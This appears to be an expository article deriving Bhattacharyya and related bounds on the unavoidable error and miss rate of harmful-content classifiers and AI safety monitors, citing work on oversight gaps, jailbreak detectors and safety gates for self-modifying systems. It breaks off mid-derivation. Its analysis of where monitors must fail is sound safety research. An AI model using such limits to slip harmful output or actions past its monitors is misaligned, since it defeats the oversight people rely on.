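# Bhattacharyya bounds on the Bayes error and the lowest possible miss rate of a harmful-content classifier

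## The classifier, its two kinds of error and the overlap between benign and harmful content

A harmful-content classifier is a program that determines whether to flag a post, a prompt or a chatbot's reply as breaking a policy. Social networks run classifiers on what their users write, and AI companies run them on the prompts people send to language models and on the models' replies. Some classifiers are small models trained only for this task. Others are general-purpose language models that are given the policy and instructed to return a verdict such as "block" or "allow".

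All harmful-content classifiers make mistakes. Better engineering removes many of them, but some may be unavoidable. If harmless and harmful messages often look the same to the classifier, no rule can be right every time, however much computing power it uses. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which the Indian statistician Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya developed in the 1940s, measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives lower and upper bounds on the lowest achievable error rate. The question is whether a measured overlap proves that every monitor must miss some harmful content. A "monitor" here is any rule, automatic or human, for deciding whether to flag a message or exchange based on some information about it, so a classifier is one kind of monitor.

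### Features, thresholds and errors

A monitor's features are the information it uses to classify a message, such as the message's words, an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text), the internal activations of the model that is answering, or the account's history. The monitor cannot distinguish two messages with the same features, so it can flag one and pass the other only by chance. How well it can separate harmful messages from benign ones therefore depends on two distributions of feature values, P0 among benign messages and P1 among harmful ones.

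Statistics lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University begin with the two extremes. If P0 and P1 are identical, the features carry no information about harm, so a rule that uses them can do no better than one that ignores them. If no feature value occurs in both groups, a lookup table could sort every message correctly.

Real benign and harmful content tends to overlap partially. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a question about viral surface proteins, where the right response depends on who is asking and why. A virology student and someone who wants to build a pathogen can type the same sentence. If the monitor reads only that sentence, the sentence has nonzero probability under both P0 and P1, and the monitor will misclassify one of the two people.

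Most monitors reduce each message's features to a score and flag the message if its score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of benign messages that the monitor flags. The miss rate, β, is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, so the detection rate is 1 − β. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more benign ones. The extreme thresholds, which flag everything (α = 1, β = 0) or nothing (α = 0, β = 1), are useless.

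The ideal score is the ratio P1(x)/P0(x), which is how common a feature value x is among harmful messages divided by how common it is among benign ones. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in the 1930s that, for any cap on the false-alarm rate, flagging the values with the highest ratio catches the largest share of harmful messages.

Actual models fall at very different points on this trade-off. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a range of language models on the same items, roughly 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Operators usually have a firm view of how many false alarms they can accept, since false alarms annoy users and overload human reviewers. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, therefore measures the fraction of unsafe items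 a classifier catches when the operator tolerates wrongly blocking 1% or 5% of safe ones.

The overall error rate is one way to combine α and β into a single figure, weighting each by the share of messages it applies to. If π1 is the prevalence (the share of all messages that are harmful) and π0 = 1 − π1, the overall error rate is π0·α + π1·β. The Bayes error is the lowest overall error rate that any rule using the given features can reach. At each feature value x, the best rule chooses the class with the larger of π0·P0(x) and π1·P1(x), and the smaller term is what x adds to the error rate. The Bayes error is therefore the sum of the smaller terms over all feature values.

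The balanced error is the unweighted average (α + β)/2, so it ignores prevalence. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) explain in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that this is useful when one class is rare, because a classifier that always predicts the common class then has an overall error rate near zero even though it doesn't distinguish the classes at all.

### Measuring the overlap

Two measures describe how much P0 and P1 overlap. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P0 and P1 give to any one set of feature values, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between P0 and P1. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is the sum, or for continuous features the integral, of √(P0·P1) over all feature values. Identical distributions have TV = 0 and BC = 1, while distributions with no overlap have TV = 1 and BC = 0.

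Suppose a monitor uses a single feature, a crude word-list score that can be low, middle or high.

| Feature value | P0 (benign) | P1 (harmful) | √(P0·P1) | Difference between P0 and P1 | Smaller of P0 and P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.265 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.265 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.729 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

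The fourth column gives a Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) of about 0.73. The total variation distance (TV) is half of 1.2, or 0.6. The best possible rule has a balanced error of half of 0.4, or 0.2.

We can check that last figure by trying the rules. Flagging only "high" messages gives α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and flagging "middle" messages as well gives α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Both rules have an average error of 0.2, as does flagging "high" messages and tossing a coin for each "middle" one. Flagging everything or nothing gives an average error of 0.5.

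No rule can do better. Let S be the set of feature values that a monitor flags. Its false-alarm rate is P0(S) and its miss rate is 1 − P1(S), so its balanced error is ½ − ½(P1(S) − P0(S)). By the definition of TV, P1(S) − P0(S) is at most TV, so the balanced error is at least ½(1 − TV). Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same result for AI safety monitors in terms of accuracy, and notes that the inequality is classical. The best balanced accuracy is ½ + ½TV, whatever the monitor's capability. With TV = 0.6, balanced accuracy is at most 80%.

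BC gives only upper and lower bounds on the exact answer, through an inequality that needs its own derivation. But it is often easier to compute. For example, it has a closed formula for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

The rule that minimises overall error depends on prevalence. If only one message in a hundred is harmful, the smaller terms in the invented case all belong to the harmful group, and the Bayes error is 0.01. The rule that reaches it flags nothing and so misses every harmful message. Flagging only "high" catches 70% of the harm but has an overall error of about 0.10. Flagging nothing minimises overall error whenever prevalence is below one in eight. A low Bayes error therefore doesn't imply a low miss rate, and turning a limit on the overall error into a limit on the miss rate at a chosen α takes a further step.

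Overlap also depends on which benign messages the harmful ones are compared with. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tests a detector that uses signals from inside a model to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk the model out of its safety rules. The detector clearly separated harmful prompts from routine requests to an assistant, but the same detector showed more overlap when the benign prompts were on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story. A platform for creative writing and a customer-service bot could therefore have quite different values of BC, even with the same features and the same definition of harm.

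Word frequencies can overlap heavily even when whole posts are easy to tell apart, so one overlap can't stand in for the other. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) compared the word frequencies of hateful, offensive and neutral posts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was low in every dataset, and was 0.118 between hateful and neutral posts in the paper's own collection. This figure compares the frequencies of single words, but a post contains many words, each adding a little evidence, so whole posts may be much easier to tell apart than it suggests.

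### Three causes of error

A monitor's balanced error of, say, 30% may come from overlap in the features, too little training or a poorly chosen threshold. Only overlap sets a floor, meaning a proved lower limit on an error rate for stated features, distributions and label definition.

The threshold is the easiest of these to fix. In the invented case, a monitor that flags everything has a balanced error of 0.5. The floor accounts for 0.2 of this, and moving the cut-off removes the other 0.3. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on how far a safety detector's error can exceed the Bayes error. Part of that bound comes from using a single global threshold with a fixed limit on false alarms, and this part can remain even when the detector has learned its score perfectly.

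Training is harder to rule out as a cause. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on filters that guard a language model against jailbreaks, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test set and on 26% of those in another, GPQA. The paper attributes the higher rate mainly to the classifier's limited capability, and larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. The 26% figure therefore does not by itself show that advanced chemistry and dangerous chemistry are inseparable.

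Hu's comparison includes a similar case. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training on step-by-step reasoning. On the same items, the false-alarm rate fell from 85% to 17%, while the miss rate rose from 8% to 21%. The balanced error therefore fell from about 46% to about 19%. The gain probably comes partly from a better threshold and partly from better separation of harmful from benign items, but either way 46% was not the lowest error possible on these items.

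A working classifier gives an upper limit on the lowest possible error. If a monitor reaches a balanced error of 19% on a given population, the best possible balanced error on that population is 19% or lower, sampling error aside. Finding more classifiers that fail doesn't establish a lower limit, however many are tested.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tests gates that accept or reject changes an AI system proposes to itself. Five families of classifier, each trained on 300 labelled examples, all failed the test, including the rule that would be optimal for Gaussian data. The paper takes this as confirmation that overlap is to blame. That may be right, but the Gaussian rule is optimal only if the features are Gaussian and their parameters are estimated well, so its failure could have other causes. Proving a floor on the error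 requires a statement about P0 and P1 themselves, which BC would supply.

Xu offers a tidy way to keep the causes apart. Take some class of monitors, for instance all those that know what a postal address looks like but not which addresses are in the database. Let TV_H be the largest difference between P1(S) and P0(S) that a monitor in this class can exploit. The balanced error of any monitor in the class then splits into three parts, none of them negative:

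- ½(1 − TV), which no monitor with these features can avoid;
- ½(TV − TV_H), the price of what this class of monitors does not know;
- whatever remains, which this particular monitor loses by using its information badly.

Weak training can show up in either of the last two parts, and a bad threshold belongs in the last.

The part of the error that no classifier can avoid depends on the features used. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University repeat a piece of data-mining folklore, that finding the right features matters more than choosing the classifier, and the algebra supports it. Features that a model has learned can also change. *DeepSight* (2026) found that safe and harmful prompts lay close together inside the language model Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and argues that retraining could separate the two groups but new thresholds or prompts could not. Its evidence is the separation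 between the centres of the two groups, which is weaker evidence than a measure of their overlap, because groups with the same centre can still differ in spread and a monitor could use that difference to tell them apart.

### Existing work on this use of the coefficient

Limited searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no published work that uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient to certify a lower bound on the miss rate of a deployed harmful-content classifier. They could have missed a paper that uses different terms. The components exist separately, so it is a little surprising that nobody seems to have combined them.

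*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) computes the Bhattacharyya coefficient over embeddings to measure how much removing toxic posts distorts the remaining discussion, but it draws no conclusion about misses. The bounds on the Bayes error appear in *VERSE* (2026), where the task is to work out which of two causes explains an AI agent's failure.

Some proofs also use overlap to derive limits on safety monitors, but with other methods and for other targets. Xu studies monitors that check for one customer's data leaking into another's session. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies guardrails that approve or block AI agents' actions, and shows that the trade-off between false blocks and misses has a limit that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, uses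 a different measure, the Rényi divergence, to derive a limit for gates on self-modifying systems.

The guarantees researchers have certified for harmful-content filters are different from a lower bound on the error of any possible classifier. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies an upper bound, that a filter's risk stays below a target. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, prove that three toxicity classifiers leave gaps inside regions built around known harmful examples, but another classifier might have no such gap.

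*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a paper on website fingerprinting, is perhaps the closest model for estimating a lower limit on a harmful-content classifier's error. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper guesses which site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. The paper estimates a lower limit on the eavesdropper's error from the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, using a theorem that holds as the amount of data approaches infinity. Nobody seems to have done the same for harmful content, so the case for a lower limit there has to rely on general statistics and on studies of safety monitors built for other purposes.

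## How overlap limits the overall error rate

A few lines of algebra turn BC into an upper and a lower bound on the Bayes error, without assuming anything about the shape of the two distributions. Some rule has an error no higher than the upper bound, and no rule can have an error below the lower bound. The terminology can be confusing because engineers usually use "the Bhattacharyya bound" to mean the upper bound, as Hellman and Raviv (1970) do in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*.

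### Deriving the two bounds

Let e be the Bayes error, and at each feature value x let a = π0·P0(x) and b = π1·P1(x). Then e is the sum of min(a, b) over all x, or the integral if the features are continuous.

The upper bound needs one fact: the smaller of two non-negative numbers is never larger than √(ab), their geometric mean. (If a ≤ b, then a = √(a·a) ≤ √(a·b).) Putting √(ab) in place of min(a, b) at every feature value gives

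e ≤ √(π0π1)·BC.

The Bhattacharyya upper bound is useful to a designer who wants a guarantee about performance. It can't show that a monitor must miss anything, because the error can be small even when the bound is large.

The floor takes four steps.

1. At each feature value, call the smaller of a and b m and the larger M. The m's add up to e. All the a's and b's together add up to 1, because every message is either benign or harmful, so the M's add up to 1 − e.
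2. The product m·M equals a·b, whichever of the two is smaller. The sum of √m·√M is therefore √(π0π1)·BC.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds that the square of a sum of products u·v is at most the sum of the u² times the sum of the v². With u = √m and v = √M, it gives π0π1·BC² ≤ e(1 − e).
4. The Bayes error is never above ½, and e(1 − e) rises steadily as e goes from 0 to ½. So e must be at least the smaller root of the quadratic equation e(1 − e) = π0π1·BC²:

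e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 4π0π1·BC²)).

At equal prevalence, the lower bound simplifies to e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − BC²)) and the upper bound to e ≤ ½BC. In the invented word-list example, BC is 0.729, so the best rule's error must lie between 15.8% and 36.5%. The rule's actual error is 20%.

The formula also gives the right answers at the extremes. The floor is zero when BC = 0, and when BC = 1 it equals the prevalence of the rarer class, which is the error rate of a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the more common class. The floor on overall error is therefore tiny when harmful messages are rare, however much the classes overlap.

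Hudimoto proved the lower bound on the Bayes error in *A note on the probability of the correct classification* (1957), before most of the literature on the upper bound was published.

### Why the same BC can go with different error rates

At equal prevalence, each bound is exact for some pair of distributions at every value of BC, so nobody can tighten either bound using BC alone. At other prevalences, the upper bound can be needlessly high, because the Bayes error never exceeds the prevalence of the rarer class. For example, if 1% of messages are harmful and BC is 0.9, the upper bound is about 9%, but the error can't be above 1%.

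Suppose a feature has only two values, and 80% of harmful messages have one value while 80% of benign messages have the other. BC is then 0.8, and the floor and the Bayes error are both 20%. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality here because the evidence is equally strong at both values, with odds of four to one.

Now suppose that 40% of harmful messages are word-for-word the same as 40% of benign ones, and that the other 60% in each group have features that never occur in the other group. A monitor must guess on the shared messages but can sort the rest perfectly, so the Bayes error is again 20%. But BC is only 0.4, so the lower bound drops to 4.2%, and this time it is the upper bound that equals the Bayes error.

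This second case resembles a virology student and a would-be pathogen builder typing the same sentence. Unavoidable error is most plausible when some messages are truly ambiguous and the rest are clear, but the BC floor is weakest there. If 40% of each group is known to be indistinguishable, it is better to use that fact directly than to rely on BC.

Conversely, a BC of 0.8 on its own leaves the Bayes error anywhere from 20% to 40% at equal prevalence.

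### The formula for Gaussian features

BC has a closed formula when both distributions are Gaussian. Let μ0 and μ1 be the means of the features among benign and harmful messages. Let Σ0 and Σ1 be the covariance matrices, which record how widely the features spread and how they vary together, and let Σ be the average of the two matrices. Then BC = exp(−k), where

k = ⅛(μ1 − μ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0) + ½ ln( det Σ / √(det Σ0 · det Σ1) ).

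The first term is one eighth of the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the average spread. Each independent feature adds to this term, so a hundred such features whose means differ by 0.2 standard deviations contribute as much as one feature whose means differ by 2 standard deviations.

The second term depends only on the covariances. It is zero when the two groups have the same covariance matrix and positive otherwise, so differing covariances make BC less than 1 even when the groups have the same mean. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 among benign messages and 3 among harmful ones. The mean term is zero, but BC is 0.775, which gives a lower bound of 18.4% on the error rate. The best rule flags messages far from the mean on either side and has an error rate of about 25.8%.

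With one feature and equal variances, only the mean term remains, and the exact error is easy to calculate. At equal prevalence, the best rule puts its threshold halfway between the means. If the means are two standard deviations apart, 15.9% of each group falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The table compares the exact error with the two bounds at several distances.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | BC | Floor | Bayes error | Upper bound |
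|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 26.5% | 30.9% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 0.607 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 0.325 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 6.8% |

The lower bound is fairly close to the Bayes error when the groups overlap heavily, but only a small fraction of it when they overlap little. It is 86% of the Bayes error when the groups are one standard deviation apart and about 20% when they are four apart. This follows from the third step of the proof. When e is small, e(1 − e) is almost e, so the lower bound is roughly π0π1·BC², the square of the upper bound. For example, if the upper bound is 10%, the lower bound is about 1%, and if the upper bound is 1%, the lower bound is about 0.01%.

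The bound therefore gives a floor high enough to matter only when the classes overlap a lot. At equal prevalence, a floor of 10% on the overall error requires a BC of 0.6, and a floor of 1% still requires about 0.2. Good features will often have a BC below 0.2, and the bound is then true but too low to be much use.

The formula can also mislead when the features are not Gaussian, because it gives the BC of the fitted Gaussians. The real distributions may overlap less, so the true Bayes error could be below the computed lower bound.

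### Why not use the exact answer?

The total variation distance determines the balanced error exactly, and a similar identity holds at any prevalence. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives it from the fact that min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|. Summing over all feature values gives

e = ½ − ½·(sum of |π0P0 − π1P1|).

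Nielsen's version is exact, and it also covers cases where a miss and a false alarm are not equally bad. BC only limits TV to a range, 1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²). In the word-list case, this range is 0.27 to 0.68, while TV computed directly from the table is 0.6. When a monitor has only a few feature values and their probabilities are known, TV is easy to compute directly, so BC is unnecessary.

The exact error is hard to compute when there are many continuous features. The absolute value changes form wherever π0P0 and π1P1 cross, so the sum becomes separate integrals over the regions where each is larger. These regions are intervals in one dimension, but in hundreds of dimensions their boundary can be a complicated surface. TU Berlin's *Performance Bounds*, a textbook chapter for engineers, notes that the exact error has a closed form when two Gaussians differ only in their means, but not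 for almost any other problem, including Gaussians with different covariances.

The integral for BC has no such boundary. The function √(P0·P1) is smooth if P0 and P1 are, and for two Gaussians it is a rescaled Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. Nielsen explains that there is also a formula whenever both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the Poisson, gamma, beta or Dirichlet distributions. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, attribute the popularity of the Bhattacharyya bounds mainly to these formulas.

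Bhattacharyya devised his measure to compare statistical populations. Kailath (1967), in *The Divergence and Bhattacharyya Distance Measures in Signal Selection*, applied it to choosing communication signals that a receiver can tell apart despite noise. Minimising the receiver's error rate directly was often too hard, so engineers optimised a simpler measure of separation. Kailath proposed −ln BC, named it the Bhattacharyya distance, and found that it gave results at least as good as those of the measure then in common use, and often better. Bhattacharyya himself had defined a different distance, according to the *Bhattacharyya distance* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

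A loose bound may be good enough for choosing between signals, because the designer only needs to know which option is better. Proving that some harmful content must get through is more demanding, since the bound's actual value matters.

### Many pieces of evidence

Unlike TV, BC multiplies across pieces of evidence that are independent of one another within each class. If a monitor receives n such pieces, each with the same BC, the combined coefficient is BCⁿ. Hellman and Raviv use this to show that the upper bound shrinks exponentially as evidence accumulates.

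Suppose each word in a post carries a weak signal, with a BC of 0.95 between benign and harmful posts. At equal prevalence, a monitor that reads one word has an error rate of at least 34%. If a post has fifty independent words, the combined BC is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, and the Bayes error lies between 0.15% and 3.8%. Words in real posts depend on one another, though, so the actual gain could be much smaller than this calculation suggests.

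In the example, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound also grows with n, because the upper bound shrinks in proportion to BCⁿ and the lower bound shrinks roughly in proportion to BC²ⁿ. The distributions determine which bound is closer to the true error rate, and the statistician Herman Chernoff worked out how in 1952.

### Chernoff's family of bounds

Chernoff's bounds generalise the first step of the upper bound. The smaller of a and b is at most √(ab), but it is also at most aˢ·b¹⁻ˢ for any s between 0 and 1. Each choice of s therefore gives an upper bound on the Bayes error:

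e ≤ π0ˢ·π1¹⁻ˢ·(sum of P0ˢ·P1¹⁻ˢ).

The midpoint, s = ½, gives the Bhattacharyya upper bound. Minimizing over s gives a bound that is at least as tight. The midpoint is already the best choice for Gaussian classes with the same covariance and equal prevalence, but in other cases the improvement can be large.

Hellman and Raviv give an example with two equally prevalent classes, one spread evenly over the values from 0 to 1 and the other over the values from 0 to 2. A value above 1 can only come from the second class, but a value below 1 could come from either. The exact Bayes error is 25%, and it halves with every further independent observation. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 0.707, so the Bhattacharyya upper bound starts at 35.4% and takes two further observations to halve. Moving the Chernoff exponent s towards one end of its range gives the exact error.

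After ten observations, the exact error is 0.049%. The Bhattacharyya upper bound is 1.6%, about 32 times the exact error, while the floor is 0.024%, about half of it. For equal-variance Gaussians, the upper bound instead shrinks at about the same rate as the exact error, and the floor shrinks far faster. We can't tell from BC alone which of these situations a monitor is in.

Every member of Chernoff's family is an upper bound on the Bayes error, so optimising s does not raise the lower bound. The textbook advice to prefer the Chernoff bound because it is tighter therefore helps someone guarantee that a detector will work, but not prove that it can't.

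Hellman and Raviv also bound the Bayes error using the equivocation, which is the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains after the monitor has read the features. They prove that the Bayes error is at most half the equivocation, which improves an earlier result by a factor of two. In the word-list case, the equivocation is 0.63 bits at equal prevalence, so the error is at most 32%. This is tighter than the 36.5% bound from BC, but it is also an upper bound.

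Their paper also covers a decision-maker who may decline to decide. All the limits so far assume that the monitor returns a verdict on every message. If the word-list monitor instead withholds a verdict on every message with a "middle" score, then at equal prevalence it sets aside 20% of messages and gets 10% of all messages wrong. That is half the 20% minimum for any rule that must decide every message. Someone must still decide on the set-aside messages, and a reviewer who sees only the word-list score would have to guess.

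### Tighter bounds

Nielsen showed that other means can replace the geometric mean in the original proof. Any mean of a and b is at least min(a, b), so it gives an upper bound. The best choice is whichever mean gives a formula for the distributions being compared. For Cauchy distributions, which have much heavier tails than Gaussians, the harmonic mean gives one. In Nielsen's example of two Cauchy distributions with the same centre, one five times as wide as the other, the Bayes error is 26.8% and the harmonic-mean bound is 37.3%.

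Nielsen also tested such bounds on another heavy-tailed family, the multivariate t-distributions, estimating the true error by random sampling. With two features, the error was 33.0% and the bound 44.8%. With twenty features and a larger difference in spread between the classes, the error was 1.7% and the bound 4.9%. Nielsen considers the bounds helpful although not very tight.

The harmonic mean can help with the floor too. Berisha and colleagues build both an upper and a lower bound from a quantity closely related to it:

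D = sum of (π0P0 − π1P1)² / (π0P0 + π1P1).

The Bayes error lies between ½(1 − √D) and ½(1 − D). At equal prevalence, both limits are provably at least as tight as those from BC. In the word-list case D is 0.45, which puts the error between 16.5% and 27.5%, compared with 15.8% and 36.5% from BC, so the improvement is almost entirely in the upper limit. D can also be estimated from samples without first modelling P0 and P1.

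Berisha and colleagues include the prevalence in their coefficient, which is 2√(π0π1) times the BC used here. The two versions are equal only when the two classes are equally prevalent.

### The floor at work in physics

Most uses of the coefficient rely on the upper bound or on BC as a measure of separation. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) uses the lower bound to prove that errors are unavoidable for a quite different kind of classifier, a physical system that jumps at random between a finite number of states. The class of the input, for example a harmless or a harmful molecule binding to a cell's receptor, sets the jump rates. The prediction depends on the system's final state.

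Computing BC for such a system would require its full behaviour under both classes. Hasegawa avoids this by finding something smaller than BC² that is easier to control: the probability that two independent runs, one for each class, finish in the same state. Both runs start in the same state, so if neither jumps they must match. From this idea comes a proof that the probability of a match is at least exp(−τ(r0 + r1)), where τ is the running time and r0 and r1 are the average jump rates at the start under the two classes. Substituting this for BC² gives, at equal prevalence,

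e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − exp(−τ(r0 + r1)))).

A system that never jumps has an error rate of at least 50%, the same as guessing. If τ(r0 + r1) is 1, the error rate is at least 10.2%, and if it is 3, at least 1.3%. Hasegawa derives a similar limit from entropy production, a measure of how irreversible the process is, so a more accurate classifier of this kind must produce more entropy.

The method carries over to other classifiers because the floor rises with BC, so a proved lower limit on BC is enough to prove a floor. An overestimate of BC can give a "floor" that is higher than a real monitor's error rate. To apply the method to harmful content, we therefore still need a guarantee that benign and harmful messages overlap by at least a certain amount.

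Replacing BC² with the probability that a random benign message and a random harmful one have the same score can make the lower bound on the Bayes error much looser. In the word-list case, BC² is 0.53 but this probability is only 0.18, so the replacement reduces the bound from 15.8% to 4.7%. The true Bayes error is 20%.

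## From overall error to a miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor can have a miss rate of zero even when there is a positive lower bound on its overall error. If it flags every message, all its errors are false alarms, however much P0 and P1 overlap. A useful lower bound on the miss rate therefore has to assume a limit on the false-alarm rate. For example, it could give the smallest share of harmful messages that a monitor must miss if it may flag at most 1% of benign ones.

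### How rare harm distorts the overall error

If one message in a thousand is harmful and scores follow the two Gaussians from the last section whose means are two standard deviations apart (BC = 0.607), the lower bound on the overall error is about 0.037%. The rule with the lowest overall error flags a message only if its score is at least 999 times as common among harmful messages as among benign ones, which puts the threshold about 4.5 standard deviations above the benign average. This rule misses 99.3% of harmful messages, and its overall error is 0.0997%, compared with 0.1% for flagging nothing.

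The table shows what different rules would do with a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Overall error | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 7 | 4 | 0.0997% | 63% |
| α = 0.05% | 98 | 500 | 0.14% | 16% |
| α = 1% | 372 | 9,990 | 1.06% | 3.6% |
| Threshold midway between the means | 841 | 158,500 | 15.9% | 0.5% |
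| Flag everything | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The more harm a rule in this table catches, the worse its overall error.

Prevalence doesn't change a rule's α or β, but it affects which α an operator can accept. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct. Where harm is rare, an acceptable α is usually far below 5%.

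Higher message volume also requires a lower α. If reviewers can handle 10,000 false alarms a day, α can be at most 1% with a million benign messages a day, and the best monitor for these Gaussians misses 63% of the harmful messages. With twenty million benign messages, α can be at most 0.05%, and the best monitor misses 90%. Scrivens finds the same effect for a gate whose false-acceptance rates may add up to no more than 1 over its lifetime. When safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, the best classifier can accept about 9% of the safe changes over 100 decisions, but less than 0.01% over a million.

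### Deriving the floor on misses

Let S be the set of feature values that a monitor flags. BC is a sum over all feature values, so we can split it into a sum over S and a sum over the rest, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each part. Over S, the sum of √(P0·P1) is at most √(P0(S)·P1(S)), which is √(α(1 − β)). Over the rest, it is at most √((1 − α)β). Together,

BC ≤ √(α(1 − β)) + √((1 − α)β).

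A verdict is a feature with two values, "flag" and "pass", and the right-hand side is the BC of that feature. So the inequality means that replacing a message with a verdict cannot reduce the overlap. This also holds for monitors that toss coins, because a coin toss that doesn't depend on the class can be treated as an extra feature that leaves BC unchanged.

The inequality is a known result. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) derive it in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* from a general bound for a large family of measures of difference between distributions. They call BC the Hellinger affinity, its usual name in this literature.

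Solving for β is easiest with angles. Write √α as sin A and √β as sin B, with both angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The right-hand side becomes sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B, which equals sin(A + B). Since this is at least BC, A + B is at least arcsin BC, and therefore

β ≥ sin²(arcsin BC − arcsin √α)

whenever the difference in the brackets is positive. Otherwise the floor is zero, which happens once α reaches BC².

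In the word-list example, BC is 0.729 and flagging only "high" messages gives α = 10%. For these values, the formula gives a lower bound of 22.6% on the miss rate. The rule's actual miss rate is 30%, and no other rule with the same α has a lower one.

We can also derive the same formula from the floor on overall error, which shows why prevalence drops out. That floor holds at every prevalence, not just the platform's, so we can choose the prevalence that gives the highest lower bound on β. With the Gaussians above and the true prevalence of 0.1%, the floor is 0.037%. This doesn't constrain β at α = 1%, because false alarms alone push the overall error far above the floor. If we instead assume that half of all messages are harmful, the average of α and β must be at least 10.2%, so β must be at least 19.5%. Assuming that 18% are harmful raises the bound to 27.5%, which is the highest from any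 prevalence and exactly what the formula gives. Mullhaupt and Peng prove the general result that knowing the lowest β at every α is equivalent to knowing the Bayes error at every prevalence.

### How much the floor gives away

The next table applies the formula to the same two Gaussians, and its last column gives the exact lowest miss rate. At α = 1%, for example, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and 62.8% of harmful messages score below it. The TV column uses the earlier limit on the balanced error, rearranged as β ≥ 1 − α − TV, with TV = 0.683. The Hölder–Rényi column uses a bound derived later.

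| False-alarm rate α | Floor from BC | Floor from TV | Hölder–Rényi floor | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 23.6% |
| 5% | 17.1% | 26.7% | 9.5% | 36.1% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 41.5% | 62.8% |
| 0.1% | 33.8% | 31.6% | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.05% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 83.5% | 90.2% |

As the operator tightens α from 1% to 0.05%, the true minimum miss rate rises from 63% to 90%, while the floor from BC rises only from 27% to 35%. At α = 0 the inequality reduces to √β ≥ BC, so the floor is BC², or 36.8% here, and allowing false alarms lowers it.

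No proof can improve the formula without using more information about P0 and P1 than their BC. Suppose every benign message has the feature value "ordinary". Of the harmful messages, 36.8% are also "ordinary", and the rest contain a phrase that never occurs in benign text. BC is again 0.607, but a monitor that flags the phrase has no false alarms and misses only 36.8% of harmful messages. Since BC is the same here as in the Gaussian case, a floor computed from BC alone must hold for both. A similar two-valued example exists at every α.

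Proving a high miss rate therefore requires a very high BC. Proving that at least half of harmful messages get through requires a BC above 0.707, even if the operator tolerates no false alarms.

### A floor that can approach 100%

With the Gaussians, unlike with the giveaway phrase, no score is proof of harm. Even very high scores sometimes occur among benign messages, so a monitor with almost no false alarms has to let almost every message through. A bound that uses this fact must depend on how strong the evidence of harm can get.

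The Rényi divergence does so. For an order λ above 1, it is

D = (1/(λ − 1))·ln(sum of P1^λ·P0^(1−λ)).

The same formula with λ = ½ gives −2 ln BC, so BC belongs to this family. At orders above 1, the values where P1 is many times P0 dominate the sum.

The proof is short.

1. The detection rate 1 − β is the sum of P1 over the flagged set S. Write each term as (P1/P0)·P0.
2. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that this sum is at most (sum over S of (P1/P0)^λ·P0)^(1/λ) times (sum over S of P0)^((λ−1)/λ).
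3. The sum of P0 over S is α. Extending the other sum from S to all feature values can only increase it, and it then equals e^((λ−1)D).

The result is

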